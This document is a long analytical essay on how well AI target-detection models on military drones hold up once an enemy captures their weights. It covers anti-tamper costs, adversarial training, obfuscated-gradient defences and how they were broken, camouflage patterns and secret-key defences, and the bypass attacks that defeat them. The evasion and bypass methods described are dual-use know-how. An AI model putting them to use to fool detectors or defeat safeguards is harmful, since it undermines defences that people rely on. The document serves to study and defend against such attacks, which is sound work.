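Some drones may need no anti-tamper protection under these rules. DAU's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, guidance from the Pentagon's acquisition university, says that not all programmes have critical program information. Such information normally consists of capabilities unique to the Defense Department. An ordinary commercial computer hardly fits that description, though the model weights stored on it might.

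A Pentagon briefing published by the American defence-industry association NDIA (2023) lists the protections used during development, such as cyber controls, physical security and staff vetting. None of these applies to the drone once it takes off.

### Paying for protection on a cheap drone

The U.S. Air Force requested $47.2 million for the Pentagon's central anti-tamper office in its budget for the 2020 financial year. That money covers work such as developing policy and coordinating it across the department, so it can't be used to calculate a cost per weapon. It does suggest that the Pentagon's approach to anti-tamper protection suits fighter aircraft better than plywood drones.

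Versions of the Jetson Orin start at $249, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Euromaidan Press puts the price of a Hornet at $5,000 to $12,000. If protection added $100 to each drone, a Hornet would cost 1 or 2 per cent more, which is easy to justify. A Molniya with $500 of materials would cost 20 per cent more, so the same budget would buy a sixth fewer. Ukraine produced close to three million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Spending even $20 on each would have cost about $60 million, though only the drones that carry a model would need protection.

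The Jetson Orin already supports secure boot and encrypted storage, so using them requires no extra parts, mostly just engineers' time and extra work for the crews. If crews have to load a key before each flight, they will sometimes load the wrong one, and the drone will fly without its model. They also need a supply of keys near the front, and surplus keys can be captured, as they were on the Pueblo.

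Other drones use computers not designed with capture in mind. The Molniya-2R, a reconnaissance version of the Molniya, has a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer popular with hobbyists, and a Chinese mini PC running Windows 11, according to BGR's *Russia Is Turning Cheap Attack Drones Into Recon Tools Using Common Tech*.

Russia seems not to have used encryption even where the hardware allowed it. Tom's Hardware reports that the modules from the July attack on Zaporizhzhia and those in intact test drones were all unencrypted. The drones could reportedly recognise propane tanks, among other objects, and Zaporizhzhia's defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around the tanks to confuse the image recognition.

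Encryption might have kept the target list hidden for longer, but the reports don't establish that anyone put up the sheeting because of what was in the code. After a drone had flown at a petrol station, the defenders already had reason to worry about propane tanks.

### What slows the examiners down

Researchers at an institution under Ukraine's defence ministry document each recovered weapon, dismantle it, trace its parts to their manufacturers, and work out what each part does. In October 2026 they showed the Kyiv Independent a Geran-3 and antenna chips with the markings scratched off. "Removing markings does not make identification impossible," one of them said, but it can mean that identifying a part takes special equipment and scarce time instead of a glance at the label.

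The researchers believed that Russia had removed the markings to hide how Western electronics reach its factories, not to protect the design. Russia also doesn't remove them consistently. The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026) reports that a Geran-4 shot down in August contained nearly 100 foreign components, most of which Ukrainian intelligence attributed to American companies. Twelve of the components still had markings that showed when they were made.

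Reconstructing a piece of Russian technology can take the researchers months or even years. They blamed a shortage of equipment, money and expertise, and said that some electronic parts are nearly impossible to decipher without proprietary information that manufacturers are often unwilling to share. These difficulties are reasons to expect hardware protection to delay an adversary considerably. But the researchers' estimate was for electronics in general and can't be applied directly to a neural network on a widely sold computer. They also thought that Russia probably had similar institutions several times the size of theirs, so the same protection might delay Russia less.

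A specialist at a workshop run by a Ukrainian naval electronic-warfare regiment gave RFE/RL's Ukrainian service a more encouraging account in June 2026, in which encryption had slowed his team down but not stopped it. He said the team studies strike drones such as the Molniya relatively quickly because there are so many of them. Reconnaissance drones are harder, and getting at encrypted data takes long, painstaking work by hand. The team spent longest on the Orlan, a reconnaissance drone, and learned that the same circuit board could serve in the aircraft or in its ground station, depending on the settings.

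Russian technicians make similar claims about Ukrainian drones. In January 2025, Lenta.ru carried a state news agency's report that technicians from a Russian regiment had extracted firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, from Ukrainian drones in field conditions. One of them said Ukrainian engineers shared the same basic firmware in several versions. Nobody has verified this, and extracting flight-control firmware does not show that the technicians could extract a protected model. If the account is true, the drones had no protection that required a laboratory to defeat.

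### Malware for the captor

Ukraine may also have put software on its drones to obstruct anyone who examines or reuses them. SAN's *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* describes a video in which the malware is said to damage a computer's USB port, block reprogramming, or let someone hijack the drone when its new owner flies it. Some versions could supposedly reveal the new operator's location.

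The evidence for this is weak. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua traced the story to a social media user and to the Telegram channel of a Russian project that trains drone operators. Euromaidan Press's summary of a Forbes analysis also relies on a video shared on social media, and SAN says only that the video appears to come from Russian sources. All three reports therefore go back to Russian complaints. The story is plausible, since Russian units do reuse captured drones and Ukraine has plenty of capable programmers, but it is unconfirmed.

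Even if the story is true, such malware would do more to discourage reuse at the front than to protect a model. A soldier who plugs a captured drone into his only laptop could lose the laptop, but a specialist workshop that has heard the story can use an isolated computer and treat a burnt-out port as a minor expense.

### One readable drone in ten thousand

A defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. If the drones had no protection and Russia recovered one in every thousand with its memory readable, as in the earlier example, it would get a readable Hornet about every nine days. If protection works nine times out of ten, the rate falls to one in 10,000 and the average wait rises to three months. Russia would still have about a 63 per cent chance of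 getting at least one readable Hornet in those three months.

Protection that works 90 per cent of the time gives about twelve weeks on average before an adversary first captures a model it can read. That could be well worth $100 a drone, but it doesn't justify keeping the same model in service for a year.

The estimate also assumes that each success is luck, but an enemy who has learned how to open one drone's computer will probably find the next easier, and mass production supplies plenty of drones to learn on. The first protected model might take months to read and the next one only days, unless the army also changes the protection.

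After reading the weights, the enemy still has to develop a countermeasure. The Ukrainian researchers say that an effective one usually takes four to six months, so protection that adds a month would lengthen the wait by roughly a fifth. It adds no delay for countermeasures that don't require the weights, such as striped paint or metal reflectors.

For a cheap drone, it makes sense to use the chip's built-in protection and erase the key after a failed attack. Expensive anti-tamper protection makes more sense for a model that is installed on few weapons and takes a long time to replace.

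## How well can a model hold up when the enemy has its weights?

Developers can train a model to keep much of its accuracy against an enemy who has its weights, but nobody has built one as dependable as a good cipher. Under the strictest reading of Kerckhoffs's principle, a detector must still find trucks after the enemy has read every weight and designed paint to defeat it.

Detectors that haven't been specially trained to resist attacks can fail badly when the enemy has their weights. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) describes an attack that used a common detector's weights to alter 500 photographs of everyday scenes. The detector's score for finding and identifying objects fell from 33.51 to 0.02 out of 100. The same attack lowered the score of a different detector, whose weights it did not use, only from 53.74 to 45.03.

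### Training against the attacker

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it, and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a formula. With a limit on how much each pixel can change, it is

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x, y)</sub> [ max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

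- x is a picture and y is its correct label, such as "truck".
- θ stands for all the model's weights.
- δ is the change the attacker makes to the picture, ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel, and ε is the limit on it.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
- E is the average over all the pictures the model might meet.

In the inner part, max, the enemy uses the weights to find the permitted change that does the most harm. In the outer part, min, the developer chooses weights that make this worst case as mild as possible on average. The formula already assumes a white-box attacker.

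Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. After each step, it moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. To check whether the search was missing much worse changes, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the results were almost equally bad for the model each time. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the search usually gets close to the worst case, at least among attacks that follow gradients.

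Each step of the search takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so ten steps per picture make training take roughly eleven times as much computing. An army can do this extra computing at home, and shortcuts can reduce it. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs far more capacity to resist attacks than to classify unaltered pictures. This larger network has to run on the drone, and a cheap drone's computer may not have room for it.

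RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such models on small photographs in ten everyday classes. The attacker has the weights and may change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of its range. In April 2026 the leaderboard included these results:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' model | 87.14% | 44.04% |
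| Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |

On the ten-class test, the best model still gets more than a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong, even though its developers trained a very large network with 300 million extra synthetic images. On a harder version with 100 classes, the best model classified only 42.66 per cent of attacked pictures correctly. The top ten entries on the ten-class test all date from 2023 or 2024, and newer gains elsewhere are modest. *S2O* (2026), for example, reports gains of 2.2 and 3.4 percentage points under attack for two networks on larger photographs.

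Robust training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, the robust models averaged 8.5 points lower than ordinary models with the same architecture. They averaged 17.9 points lower than the best ordinary model, but that gap also reflects differences in design and training data.

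Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many targets carry an effective disguise. Suppose a drone's detector behaved like the first two models in the table, and a share p of the enemy's trucks wore a pattern designed with its weights. The two would find equally many trucks when

94.78 × (1 − p) = 87.14 × (1 − p) + 44.04 × p,

which gives p ≈ 0.15. If more than about one truck in seven wears the pattern, the robust model does better. Trucks seen from the air are not thumbnails, but an army that expects the enemy to capture its model and paint its trucks should accept some loss of ordinary accuracy.

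### Defences that only hid the weakness

Many defences looked much better than adversarial training until somebody attacked them properly. The standard white-box attack relies on the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel. If a defence disrupts the gradient calculation, the attack can fail and make the model look safe, even though images that fool it still exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which this happens, and an answer to each:

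| How the defence hides the gradient | How the attacker gets round it |
|---|---|
| It includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding each pixel to a few levels | Run the real model forwards, but use a smooth approximation of that step when calculating the gradient |
| It changes the picture or the network at random | Average the gradient over many random changes |
| It repeats a calculation so often that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous | Rewrite the problem in other variables that avoid the repeated calculation |

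Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers all claimed they could withstand a white-box attacker. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, reducing the accuracy of four to zero. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the better one, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47 per cent accuracy under attack. Its score of 44.04 per cent on RobustBench suggests that years of stronger attacks have lowered its accuracy by only a few more points.

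After this, researchers were supposed to test each defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed against that defence. Many did, but not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that these attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own.

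Researchers rely heavily on AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as RobustBench's standard tool. AutoAttack is a useful minimum test, but other attacks can lower a model's score further. One RobustBench entry scored 75.28 per cent against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack with an approximated gradient reduced its score to 73.10 per cent. Another entry fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when its testers added attacks designed on a related model.

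For a weapon, hiding the gradient is security through obscurity, since the defence works only until the enemy finds a better calculation. An army can ask its suppliers to run some simple checks from Athalye and colleagues. If attackers without the weights do better than attackers with them, the gradient is probably misleading. If an attack still fails when the tester can change the picture without limit, the attack is flawed, because replacing the whole picture would defeat any detector.

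Certified robustness avoids this contest by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. One method calculates how much each number inside the network can change within that limit, then checks whether the final answer could change. Another, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of the picture and uses the most common answer, which is guaranteed with high probability if the majority is clear enough. Certification has serious drawbacks. A small model on RobustBench has a provable accuracy of 32.24 per cent under attack, but gets only 44.73 per cent of unaltered pictures right. Smoothing can take thousands of runs per frame, which is impractical for a drone processing live video. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports a faster certified method with fewer false alarms,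 but it detects only that a picture has been altered, and a drone would still have to identify what the picture shows.

### Detectors and printed patterns

Developers can replace the formula's limit on the size of changes with any set of changes they expect, such as arbitrary colours on part of the target. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this for detectors by combining small, strong patches with faint changes to the whole picture. One detector scored 60.2 and 56.4 out of 100 on people wearing two kinds of pattern designed to hide them, and the first result was 29.7 points better than earlier defences. They reused calculations to keep the computation needed for training close to normal.

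Training on patches alone protected poorly against patterns that covered the whole body. Doubling the patch size made the model worse, perhaps because the patches then hid too much of the person for the model to learn from. A developer preparing for trucks painted all over with such patterns could face the same problem.

The closest published test to a drone looking for vehicles comes from Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*. They trained car detectors on hundreds of aerial photographs, instead of the tens of thousands that robustness research usually assumes. Conventional adversarial training was unstable with so few pictures. Their method blacks out the background during part of training and pastes random patches onto the cars, so that the detector learns to rely on the car and ignore things stuck to it.

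They then attacked the detectors with patterns for a car's roof. The table gives the average score for real cars. A detector normally reports a car only when that car's score exceeds 0.5.

| Test | Ordinary training on the site's pictures | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Street camera, no pattern | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street camera, pattern designed without the detector's weights | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street camera, pattern designed with its weights | 0.14 | 0.62 |
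| Drone over a car park, pattern designed with its weights | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Printed pattern on a real car, designed without its weights | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Motion blur, no pattern | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The improvement is large, but 0.62 is too optimistic as a worst case. When Wang and colleagues varied their attack, the most effective version lowered the average to 0.48, so many cars would have gone unreported. They also designed their printed patterns against the original, undefended detector. An enemy with a captured drone would design patterns against the fielded model's weights, and might do better.

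Motion blur lowered ARMOR's average score for unpatterned cars to 0.65 but barely affected the ordinarily trained detector. A fast drone with a cheap camera could therefore lose more from this kind of training than the street-camera results suggest. But the method also helped a detector that takes up only 5 megabytes. Against a pattern designed on a larger detector, the small one scored 0.68 with ARMOR and 0.55 with ordinary training.

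### Paint, nets, decoys, smoke and weather

A good RobustBench score is weak evidence that a model will withstand what soldiers do to vehicles. Suppose a dark green panel has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and someone paints a white stripe on it with a brightness of 0.9. The painted pixels change by 0.7, more than 20 times the benchmark's limit of about 0.03. But a laboratory attacker may alter every pixel in the picture, including the sky, while a truck's crew can alter only the truck and perhaps the ground around it. Li and colleagues warn that training a model against one kind of change often protects it less well against another.

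Nets and smoke remove information instead of adding a misleading pattern. If a net hides a truck's outline, a model can learn to recognise the parts that still show, provided its training pictures include trucks under nets. Thick smoke may hide the truck completely from a daytime camera, in which case no choice of weights would let the model recognise it.

Decoys cause a different problem. The formula rewards a model for keeping the label "truck" when a real truck's appearance changes, and a model that has learned to accept oddly coloured vehicles may also be more likely to mistake a convincing plywood decoy for a truck. Developers would have to train on decoys as well, but some decoys will look the same as real trucks to any camera of that quality.

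Average performance is a fairer guide to how a detector handles weather than to how it handles attacks, because weather isn't designed to defeat it. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) therefore tests detectors separately against deliberate attacks and common image faults. But bad weather can also make an attack more damaging. In simulated rain, snow, fog and changing light, ARMOR's average score against patterns designed using its weights fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

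### What DARPA's programmes have found

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on this problem, but neither has published a figure for how well a fielded weapon holds up. GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, developed defences and ways to test them. According to the government-technology outlet MeriTalk, its manager cited cryptographers as a model because their technology improved when they let others attack it. DARPA (2021) released Armory, a testbed where researchers can test their defences against known attacks.

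According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), a DARPA official said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of them to the Pentagon's AI office. The article gives no measurements, and the programme was due to wind down in the 2024 financial year. At least some of GARD's testing did not resemble battlefield conditions. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) explains that GARD's seventh evaluation pasted patterns digitally onto simulated street scenes. This method leaves out much of how light, distance and a real camera change the way a painted pattern looks.

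The newer programme, SABER, is meant to create a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems as an enemy would. DARPA says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to such systems "remain largely unknown". The defences haven't had an operational test either, which is a reason for caution about how well either the attacks or the defences would work.

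AFCEA, a defence-technology association, says SABER's plan starts with four months of preparation, followed by nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract for part of the work. DARPA also plans to vary how much the attackers know about the system, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Comparing the results could show how much a captured model helps an enemy outside the laboratory, but no SABER results appear to be public.

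### Adding a second sensor

A drone can also check its detector against a second sensor that the same paint does not affect. A thermal camera responds mainly to heat, so a pattern designed for a daytime camera will probably do little to it. Because this protection comes from physics, it doesn't depend on keeping the thermal camera's model secret. In *Towards the Realistic Evaluation of Evasion Attacks using CARLA* (2019), an early demonstration in a driving simulator, a standard detector found a stop sign using only depth measurements, which a printed pattern would not change.

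The benefit depends on how the drone combines the two sensors. Suppose a disguise hides a truck from the daytime camera 80 per cent of the time and from the thermal camera 50 per cent of the time, independently. If either camera is enough to start an attack, the truck escapes 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of the time. If both must agree, it escapes 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90 per cent of the time. Requiring agreement makes hiding easier, but it protects better against decoys and mistaken attacks because the enemy has to fool both cameras.

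A second sensor works without a radio link, so jamming the link doesn't disable it. But it adds cost, weight and power consumption, and the enemy will capture it with the rest of the drone. They can then test insulating covers for real trucks and heaters for plywood ones. SABER's attackers will have to consider how to fool both kinds of sensor at once, because their targets include a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras.

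### Checking over time

Comparing successive frames takes fewer resources. A drone could be programmed to attack only if it recognises a truck in at least eight of ten frames. Capturing ten frames takes a third of a second at 30 frames a second, and the Hornet would travel about 19 metres in that time at its reported diving speed of 200 kilometres an hour. This check filters out brief errors, but not a pattern that causes errors in frame after frame.

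Looking from another angle is a better check. In the 2019 simulation, a pattern that fooled a detector worked only from a limited range of positions, though the researchers also made a full T-shirt pattern that worked from several. A drone that circles the target is more likely to view it from an angle where the pattern fails, but circling also drains the battery and gives people on the ground more time to shoot the drone down.

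Several drones could look at an object from different sides at once and compare results. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) presents a way for machines that share what they see to estimate how much to trust each other. Jamming can cut the links they need for sharing. If all the drones carry the same model, the same paint may fool them all, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

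### Asking a human

A human operator will usually recognise a truck in strange paint, and can notice that the object in the red square is an ambulance. But people also make mistakes with blurred video, and a good decoy can fool them. Their main disadvantage here is that they need a working link when the decision is made.

Suppose jamming cuts the link before the operator has seen a target in 40 of 100 attacks. A strict rule that the operator must confirm every target gives up all 40. Letting the drone decide alone in those cases recovers some of them, but the enemy can place disguised trucks or decoys where it chooses to jam, so that the drone faces the hardest images when no operator can help.

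An army can have the operator confirm the target earlier, while the link still works. If the operator confirms a truck before the drone comes within range of a portable jammer, a human has already made the decision that paint is most likely to corrupt, and the drone only has to follow the truck. If jamming covers a wide area, the operator may be able to approve only a type of target and a search area before launch. That limits where a mistake can happen, but the model then has to identify the truck without a human check.

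## Can the secret be reduced to a small key that is easy to change?

Researchers have built image classifiers whose main secret is a small key, but changing the key isn't yet as easy as resetting the wheels of a cipher machine. In the main designs, it requires training a new model. An enemy who has the weights may be able to fool the model without finding the key.

The idea is attractive because adversarial training lowers accuracy and still leaves many errors. If a key could defend the model instead, an army could publish its algorithm, lose drones with readable weights, and protect the rest of the fleet by changing the key.

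### Shuffling the picture first

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, put a secret step between the picture and the network. If x is the picture, k the key, P the secret step and E the network, which gives each class j a score, the system's answer is

argmax<sub>j</sub> E(P(x, k))<sub>j</sub>,

the class with the highest score after the secret step. In their experiments, P rearranged the 784 pixels of a small grey picture into a fixed random order set by the key. They trained the network on pictures rearranged in that order, so it learned to classify what looks like static to a person.

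The assumed attacker knows how the system is built, has the training and test pictures, and can submit any picture and read the answer. The attacker does not have the key and cannot observe anything inside the system. The network's weights are not listed among the things the attacker has, although an enemy with a captured drone may well have them.

The toy detector described earlier, which multiplied each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, shows why shuffling might work. Its attacker changed every pixel slightly in the harmful direction. If a secret shuffle rearranges the pixels first, the detector multiplies each change by the wrong weight, and the effects largely cancel out.

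One strong attack made an unprotected network misread nearly every handwritten digit. The keyed network misread 9 to 15 per cent of the same altered digits, depending on the version of the attack. It also misread 3 per cent of unaltered digits, compared with 1 per cent for the unprotected network. The cruder fast gradient sign method was more effective against the keyed network, which misread 18 per cent of digits and 27.5 per cent of small pictures of clothes. This may be because the method makes larger changes, which also transferred better between networks without keys. Neither attack tried to get around the shuffle.

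Shuffling values across a whole picture destroys the shapes in it. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, found that a network trained on such pictures correctly classified only 65.16 per cent of colour thumbnails and 9.99 per cent of full-size photographs, even when no attacker had altered them. They therefore shuffled values only within small blocks and left each block in its place, which would preserve larger shapes such as the outline of a truck.

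Suppose a block has four grey pixels with brightnesses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the key is the order 3, 1, 4, 2. The block becomes 0.6, 0.1, 0.9, 0.4. The same order applies to every block of every picture, in training and in use. A colour block of 4 by 4 pixels is reordered the same way but has 48 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

AprilPyone and Kiya also tried inverting a secret half of the values, so that dark becomes bright, and encrypting a secret half of them. They assume the attacker has the weights and knows the algorithm but has to guess the key. The table shows their results for thumbnails in ten classes, with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and an attacker who can change each value by at most about 3 per cent of its range.

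| Secret step | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Successful attacks with a guessed key | Successful attacks after a key search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.45% | 100% | Not applicable |
| Shuffling | 91.84% | 3.30% | 3.70% |
| Inverting | 93.41% | 4.64% | 77.76% |
| Encrypting | 92.30% | 1.96% | 3.27% |

The model with encrypted values still classified 91.48 per cent of attacked thumbnails correctly. On full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, it scored 72.18 per cent without an attack and 71.43 per cent under one. A model trained with a quick form of adversarial training scored only 46.44 per cent on the attacked thumbnails, but its attacker had full access to it, while the encrypted model's attacker lacked the key.

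### Why 10<sup>61</sup> keys prove so little

The number of ways to shuffle 48 values is

48! = 48 × 47 × … × 1 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>61</sup>.

A computer that tried a trillion shuffles a second would need about 4 × 10<sup>41</sup> years to try them all. A 128-bit cipher key has far fewer possible values. If the software generates the shuffle from a 64-bit number, only about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> shuffles are possible, but trying them all would still be hopeless because each try requires running the network on a batch of pictures.

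These figures measure only how long it takes to try every key, and an attacker may not need the exact one. The clearest example is the key that sets which 24 of the 48 values to invert, which has about 3.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> possibilities. AprilPyone and Kiya started with a random guess, swapped two of its entries, and kept the swap if the network then classified more of a batch of 128 pictures correctly. They went through the 1,128 possible pairs in a block ten times, so the search took at most 11,280 tries. Attacks using the resulting key succeeded 77.76 per cent of the time.

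With a classifier, unlike a sound cipher, an attacker may be able to tell that a guess at the key is nearly right, because the classifier's accuracy may rise as the guess improves. The same search failed against shuffling and encryption, but a cleverer one might succeed.

AprilPyone and Kiya answered that an attacker needs the model's weights to run the search, and can't reuse the result because each key belongs to only one model. But an attacker can get the weights from a captured drone, and a whole fleet may share one model and one key.

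A scheme with more possible keys can be less secure. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, there are about 4 × 10<sup>229</sup> ways to choose which half of the values to invert. Yet attacks using a guessed key succeeded 98.98 per cent of the time, compared with 4.64 per cent for the smaller blocks.

Shuffling has another weakness against paint. A block that lies entirely within one white or black stripe contains 48 nearly equal values, so it looks almost the same under all 10<sup>61</sup> keys. On a truck painted like a zebra, the shuffle would mainly alter the blocks at the edges of the stripes. Nobody seems to have tested whether a keyed detector would recognise such a truck, but the shuffle disrupts faint changes from one pixel to the next, and painted stripes are much larger than that.

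### Fooling the model without the key

The most damaging attack on the block shuffle ignores the key altogether. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, gave their attacker the weights and the training pictures, and trained a small network to take the place of the secret step:

ψ* = argmin<sub>ψ</sub> E<sub>(x, y)</sub> [ L(f(h<sub>ψ</sub>(x)), y) ].

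- f is the keyed classifier, with its weights left as they are.
- h<sub>ψ</sub> is the replacement network, and ψ stands for its weights.
- L is the loss, as in adversarial training, for a picture x with the correct label y.

The attacker adjusts only ψ, until the classifier correctly classifies ordinary pictures that have passed through h. The replacement need not resemble the real shuffle, as long as the classifier works with it. The attacker then calculates adversarial examples through both networks as if there were no key.

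This bypass reduced the block shuffle's accuracy from 96.98 per cent to zero, under the same limit on changes as in AprilPyone and Kiya's tests. The defence had seemed sound because earlier attacks, designed on substitute models and tested under a different limit, left it with 69 per cent accuracy. Rusu and colleagues' attacker can train the bypass with the weights and some labelled pictures, without observing the output of the secret step. Taran and colleagues had expected this to be impossible.

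Rusu and colleagues also proposed their own keyed defence. It fits a small network to each picture, starting from random numbers that depend on a 64-bit key, and passes some of that network's internal values to the classifier instead of the pixels. With the best of the 100,000 random keys they tried, the classifier got only 57 per cent of unaltered pictures right, compared with 93.08 per cent with the true key. Their bypass attack still lowered the classifier's accuracy to 35.32 per cent. They claim only that the key hinders attacks, not that the classifier is robust. The scheme would also burden a cheap drone, because processing one thumbnail takes as much computing as running a very large classifier.

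An attacker with neither the key nor the weights could do almost as well. Attacks designed on an ordinary, adversarially trained network that used no key lowered the same classifier's accuracy to 39.20 per cent. As in the RAND thumbnail experiment, a substitute model was enough to cause most of the drop in accuracy, and the stolen weights increased the drop by a few percentage points.

With the bypass, Rusu and colleagues' classifier labelled 95.35 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, slightly more than with the true key. This casts doubt on another use of keys, which is to protect the model itself. *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020) proposed doing this with the same block shuffle, by training the model to work on pictures shuffled with the owner's key. Someone who has the weights and enough labelled pictures may be able to get the model working without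 that key.

An army would have one advantage over Rusu and colleagues' defender, because it doesn't send its training pictures into the field. The enemy would have to take and label its own pictures of vehicles. That would be fairly easy when the drone hunts the enemy's own trucks, though nobody has measured how much worse a bypass works when the attacker trains it on different pictures.

AprilPyone and Kiya had already conceded, in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), that some black-box attacks on their scheme don't need the key. They proposed having several models with different keys vote. On a drone, this would multiply the computing needed, and an enemy who captured the drone would have all the models. In 2023 the same group published a new version of the block shuffle and cited Rusu and colleagues' paper for a way to strengthen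 keyed defences, but tested it only against substitute models, not against the bypass.

The bypass also shows why publishing the algorithm is useful. Hall and colleagues argue that hiding a design tends to weaken it indirectly. Outsiders broke the block shuffle about two years after its inventors published it. If an army had adopted it in secret, the enemy might have been the first outsider to attack it.

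Choosing a new random step for every picture would leave no fixed key to steal, but defences of this kind have also done badly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got round them by averaging the gradient over many random choices. AprilPyone and Kiya tried the same method on their fixed-key models with 30 guessed keys, and it succeeded against only 1.70 per cent of pictures with shuffling, 1.58 per cent with inversion and 5.24 per cent with encryption. The difference makes sense because a randomised model has to work with every random choice it might make, so the average gradient helps the attacker. A fixed-key model works only with its own key, so its responses under 30 wrong keys are little help in finding a way to fool it.

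### Hiding the key inside the network

A key can also control how the network encodes its answer. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018), Zhao, Fu and colleagues gave each class a secret random code. The last layer produces a string of ones and zeros instead of scores for "tank" and "truck". The system answers "truck" if the string matches the code for a truck, and reports an attack if the string matches no code.

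In a test on handwritten digits, this lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures only from 99.25 to 98.62 per cent. The system rejected or correctly classified 94 to 99 per cent of the altered digits that had fooled an ordinary network. But the researchers had designed those alterations to fool the ordinary network, not the keyed one.

The scheme suits a drone poorly because a drone may have few classes. Each position in the code divides the classes into two groups. With m classes there are

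2<sup>m−1</sup> − 1

ways to do this, which gives 511 for ten digits. A ten-position code for the digits therefore has about 10<sup>27</sup> possible versions. With only tanks, trucks and missile launchers, there are three ways to divide the classes and 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 versions, few enough to try one by one. An enemy with the weights might not even need to, because it could run the last layer on pictures of each vehicle and read off the codes. Zhao and colleagues assume that this layer stays hidden.

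In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019) trained networks to keep their internal values, called activations, within secret ranges on normal pictures, then raised an alarm whenever an activation left its range. The key determines which activations are restricted and to what ranges. The check adds almost no computing and gave false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of normal pictures.

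On a small digit classifier, the trap caught 99 per cent of successful attacks that used the fast gradient sign method with large changes. It caught only 14 per cent of those that used DeepFool, which searches in repeated steps for very small changes. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that repeated-step attacks can break the trap, and say they designed it to stop attacks that need little computation and are made at scale. That is a reasonable aim for household devices, but an army that has captured a drone can spend weeks calculating one paint pattern for a thousand trucks.

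Some keys also work better than others. With three choices of limits, the trap caught 94, 92 and 61 per cent of the pictures from one repeated-step attack. An army would therefore have to test each new key before using it, whereas any wheel setting of a good cipher machine is about as safe as any other.

An alarm also has limited value on a drone that has lost its radio link. If the drone refuses to attack whatever sets off the alarm, a truck's crew can protect themselves by setting it off. The alarm would be more useful against markings that lure drones towards ambulances, because refusing to attack is then the right response.

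### When the key is in the wreck

A drone that searches for targets by itself has to carry the model's key in flight, just as it would have to carry a decryption key. If the key is stored in volatile memory, it may be gone before the enemy reaches the drone, but the enemy could still get it in three other ways.

If the captured drone still runs, the enemy can test painted panels by showing them to its camera, without extracting the key, because the drone applies the key to everything the camera records. AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker never gets answers produced with the correct key, which is not true in this case.

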